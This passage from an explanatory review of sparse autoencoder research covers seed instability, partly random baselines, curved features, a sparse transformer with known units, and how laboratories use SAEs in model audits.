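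Dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges here, so the larger ones did not cover the curve ever more finely, which Michaud and colleagues had worried would happen with common curves. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling, which would not apply to a circle, since it has no starting point. Noise may also limit splitting. Their probes for the count were typically off by about five characters, so narrower latents would have little extra detail to capture. They did see some splitting, with three latents that covered the same range of counts but responded most strongly to lines of different widths.

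T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B all had smooth curves, and three dimensions captured at least 94 per cent of the variance in the average activations. Public SAEs for the Llama and Gemma models contained latents that peaked at different positions along the line. The latents' automatic labels often sounded plausible but did not describe their role in counting.

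Whether a model had the curve depended more on its family than on its size. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 20 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent. T-Tech suspects that the training text explains the difference. If so, we cannot predict which structures a model will contain from its size.

This evidence has the same bias as the evidence from small networks. Researchers could find the curve for the character count because the count is easy to vary and measure. For the parts of the computation that involve the meaning of words, Gurnee and colleagues could rely only on the latents. Large models clearly contain some of the structures found in small ones, but we still don't know how much of a large model consists of them.

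### Partly random dictionaries with nearly the same scores

Researchers can also test SAEs on language models directly. Korznikov and colleagues, who planted the 3,200 features, asked whether the usual scores can tell a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three kinds of baseline:

- a frozen decoder, in which the dictionary directions keep their random starting values
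- a frozen encoder, in which the encoder weights keep theirs
- a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or above

The baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
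| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To test interpretability, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, such as changing the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there remains French.

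These near-ties seem to come mainly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The encoder is also trained without this constraint. With a fully frozen decoder, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

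The experiment shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE's dictionary has the right directions. In one setting, even an SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched a trained SAE at detecting concepts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. The experiment does not show that training an SAE achieves nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general.

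Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between an SAE's scores and the latents it learns when they varied the amount of training data. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million in reconstruction quality and several other scores. But in one SAE design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched those from the 500-million-token run, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million tokens.

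### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If training recovers the true features, two seeds should give the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this by pairing each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They paired the latents once by encoder weights and once by dictionary direction, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

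Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10. Each run therefore probably misses concepts that another would find.

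Bhalla and colleagues reply that curved features would produce this instability, because autoencoders trained from two different seeds can tile the same curve in different but equally good ways. This explanation predicts that the individual latents should differ between seeds, but the subspace they cover together should be the same.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found some support for this. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did much less harm to reconstruction and prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

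The unstable latents from one run also spanned roughly the same subspace as those from another. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time.

The subspace in GPT-2, however, has far more dimensions than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents covered 59 to 65 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. Any two sets of directions that each cover this much of the space will overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

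Another result seems to count against the curved-feature explanation. If finely tiled curves caused most of the instability, latents with many close neighbours should be the least stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, had expected this, but found that latents in crowded regions of Pythia-70m were more likely to reappear. Matched latents usually fired on the same tokens, so they weren't just being matched to the closest neighbour. Coarse tilings could still be unstable, since their latents are not crowded.

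The amount of instability depends heavily on the SAE:

| Source | Model | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two seeds |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 64 active | 8,192 | 64% in all three runs |
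| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 256 active | 8,192 | 3% in all three runs |

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that in an SAE with only 15 latents, 93 per cent matched across seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that often fewer than half of latents persist across seeds, and that frequent, clear latents are the most stable.

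Under 1 per cent of latents were unstable in ordinary ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, far fewer than in TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations. So the instability is not simply a property of GPT-2. But a stable latent can still be wrong, since every run may learn the same faulty latent for "starts with S".

### Evidence that some latents persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the inputs include enough combinations of these directions. They prove that any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features if its sparsity is right and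 its error is close to the lowest possible.

This predicts that latents in a small SAE will reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of up to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. About 70 per cent of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. The directions of greatest variance, a simpler alternative, mostly had no matches.

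The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. The researchers found cases of this, which suggests that larger dictionaries can undo some of the damage from splitting.

These results make it harder to dismiss latents as accidents of training. They don't show that the models use the corresponding features, and a systematic error could also persist across dictionary sizes. The proofs assume that the dictionary is nearly optimal, but in planted data, real SAEs often failed to find the right dictionary even when it was available. The experiment also doesn't cover models that generate text.

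### Circuits that read one activation in different ways

A hypothetical example shows how the single-dictionary assumption could fail in a language model. The model represents a thousand animals in a space of only fifty dimensions. Each dimension stands for an attribute, such as size or furriness, and each animal is a particular combination of them. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others read the "furry" direction, perhaps to predict that someone with allergies will sneeze.

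The model uses both the animals and the attributes as variables, but no dictionary can contain all 1,050 with the right values. The "elephant" vector is already the sum of its attributes, so adding the attributes again would double the activation's length. Halving every value would correct the length, but then none would equal the number that a circuit reads. The elephant circuit would seem to get half its input from the "elephant" latent and the other half from fifty attributes, at about 0.01 each.

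A sparsity penalty would favour latents for animals over latents for attributes, because one "elephant" latent needs a strength of 1, while fifty attributes of typical size need a total of about 7. The circuits for animal facts would then look simple, but a circuit that uses "size" would have connections to a thousand animal latents.

Some researchers reply that the attributes are the real features and the animals are only common combinations of them, like "red circle" in the experiment with colours and shapes. On this view, a model that can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes has no separate concept of an elephant. A defender of the example can answer that some circuits still respond to that exact combination, and that these circuits would be very hard to recognise from a list of fifty attributes. Much the same problem would also remain if each animal had some random dimensions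 of its own, in addition to the fifty for attributes.

Another objection is that it could be misleading to say that circuits learned at different times use the same feature. For example, if the model later learns how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble and adds this as a new attribute, new circuits might read a slightly different "elephant" direction than the old ones do. That seems right, but ordinary feature directions can also shift during training, so the problem isn't specific to this example.

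The example proves that the assumption can fail, but not that it fails in practice. In the closest case from a trained network, both AND and XOR can be read from the neurons, but the researchers had chosen which one the network should use. Settling the question would require finding two circuits in a language model that use the same part of an activation in these incompatible ways.

One way to look for features is to start from the weights, using parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original, and is optimized so that any one input needs as few of them as possible. The directions each component reads and writes suggest the features, and the components need not share a dictionary.

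In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms from several toy networks in this way. They found the individual features in a toy model of superposition and functions that a network computed across two layers. They also separated the functions in the compressed computation network, but that success is harder to interpret now that Bhagat and colleagues have traced the network's advantage to an accident of its design. None of these toy networks tested the animal example.

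### A language model with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied an intermediate case between planted data and ordinary language models. They trained a five-layer network on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token and sets the rest to zero, so its output is always a sum of eight known directions with known strengths.

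The restriction also made the neurons easier to understand. Given descriptions of individual neurons, a language model predicted when they would be active with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Small groups of neurons could also account for single predictions. After a sentence about hungry Jack looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95 per cent of the probability that the restricted model gave to "eat".

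The researchers then trained a TopK SAE on the output of the middle MLP layer, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. This output is exactly a sum of sparsely active directions, as SAEs assume, and the SAE had the correct size and sparsity. Even so, the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true direction and the nearest latent was only 0.465. The same number of random directions would reach about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 and had about a quarter of the SAE's error.

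The SAE failed to recover the correct directions on activations from real text rather than synthetic data. The result also shows that using the layer's input helps recovery. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct the layer's output, which it can do with the wrong directions, while a transcoder is trained to compute that output from the input. The transcoder still did better when Korznikov and colleagues set the wrong sparsity for both methods or changed their design.

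An ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons, trained to imitate the sparse one, spread each original neuron's activity mostly over about 20 of its own neurons. Each new neuron responded to a mixture of about 150 original ones. For example, one combined neurons related to body parts, verbs and expressions of time. The toy-model account of superposition therefore also applies to features that a network learned from text.

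The network is still tiny, and its features are mostly grammatical patterns and simple story elements. The researchers also forced it to be sparse, so we can use it to test whether an SAE recovers sparse features, but not whether frontier models have them.

### How laboratories use sparse autoencoders

Despite these problems, companies use SAEs and related dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues cite their use to debug deployed models, including at OpenAI, and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues used latents to discover which quantities a model was tracking, then switched to geometry and interventions to work out how it tracked them.

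Other tools have replaced SAEs for some purposes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs had performed poorly on practical tasks, and their team made SAE research a lower priority. If researchers already know which concept to detect and have labelled examples, a linear probe is more direct. To trace a computation, they can use transcoders or crosscoders, although these still divide curves into pieces.

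SAEs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. During an audit, for example, a latent that activates whenever a model gives a suspicious answer could be a clue to what the model is responding to. The auditor can test that clue with an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the latent's label, such as changing the prompt or intervening on the activation. The latent can therefore be useful even if it isn't a true feature. If it is one piece of a curve or has absorbed part of another feature, the experiment may fail or give a puzzling result, but the auditor loses only the time spent on it.

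Claims about what a model does not represent are much less reliable. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features could help show that it will never lie. This would require the list to be complete and each latent to fire whenever its feature is present, but current SAEs meet neither condition. A concept may have no latent because it is rare, because common curves took up the available latents, or because the model stores it in a form that a single direction can't capture.

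Training more SAEs would reveal some of the missing concepts, but probably not all of them. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as they added seeds and seemed likely to level off above zero.
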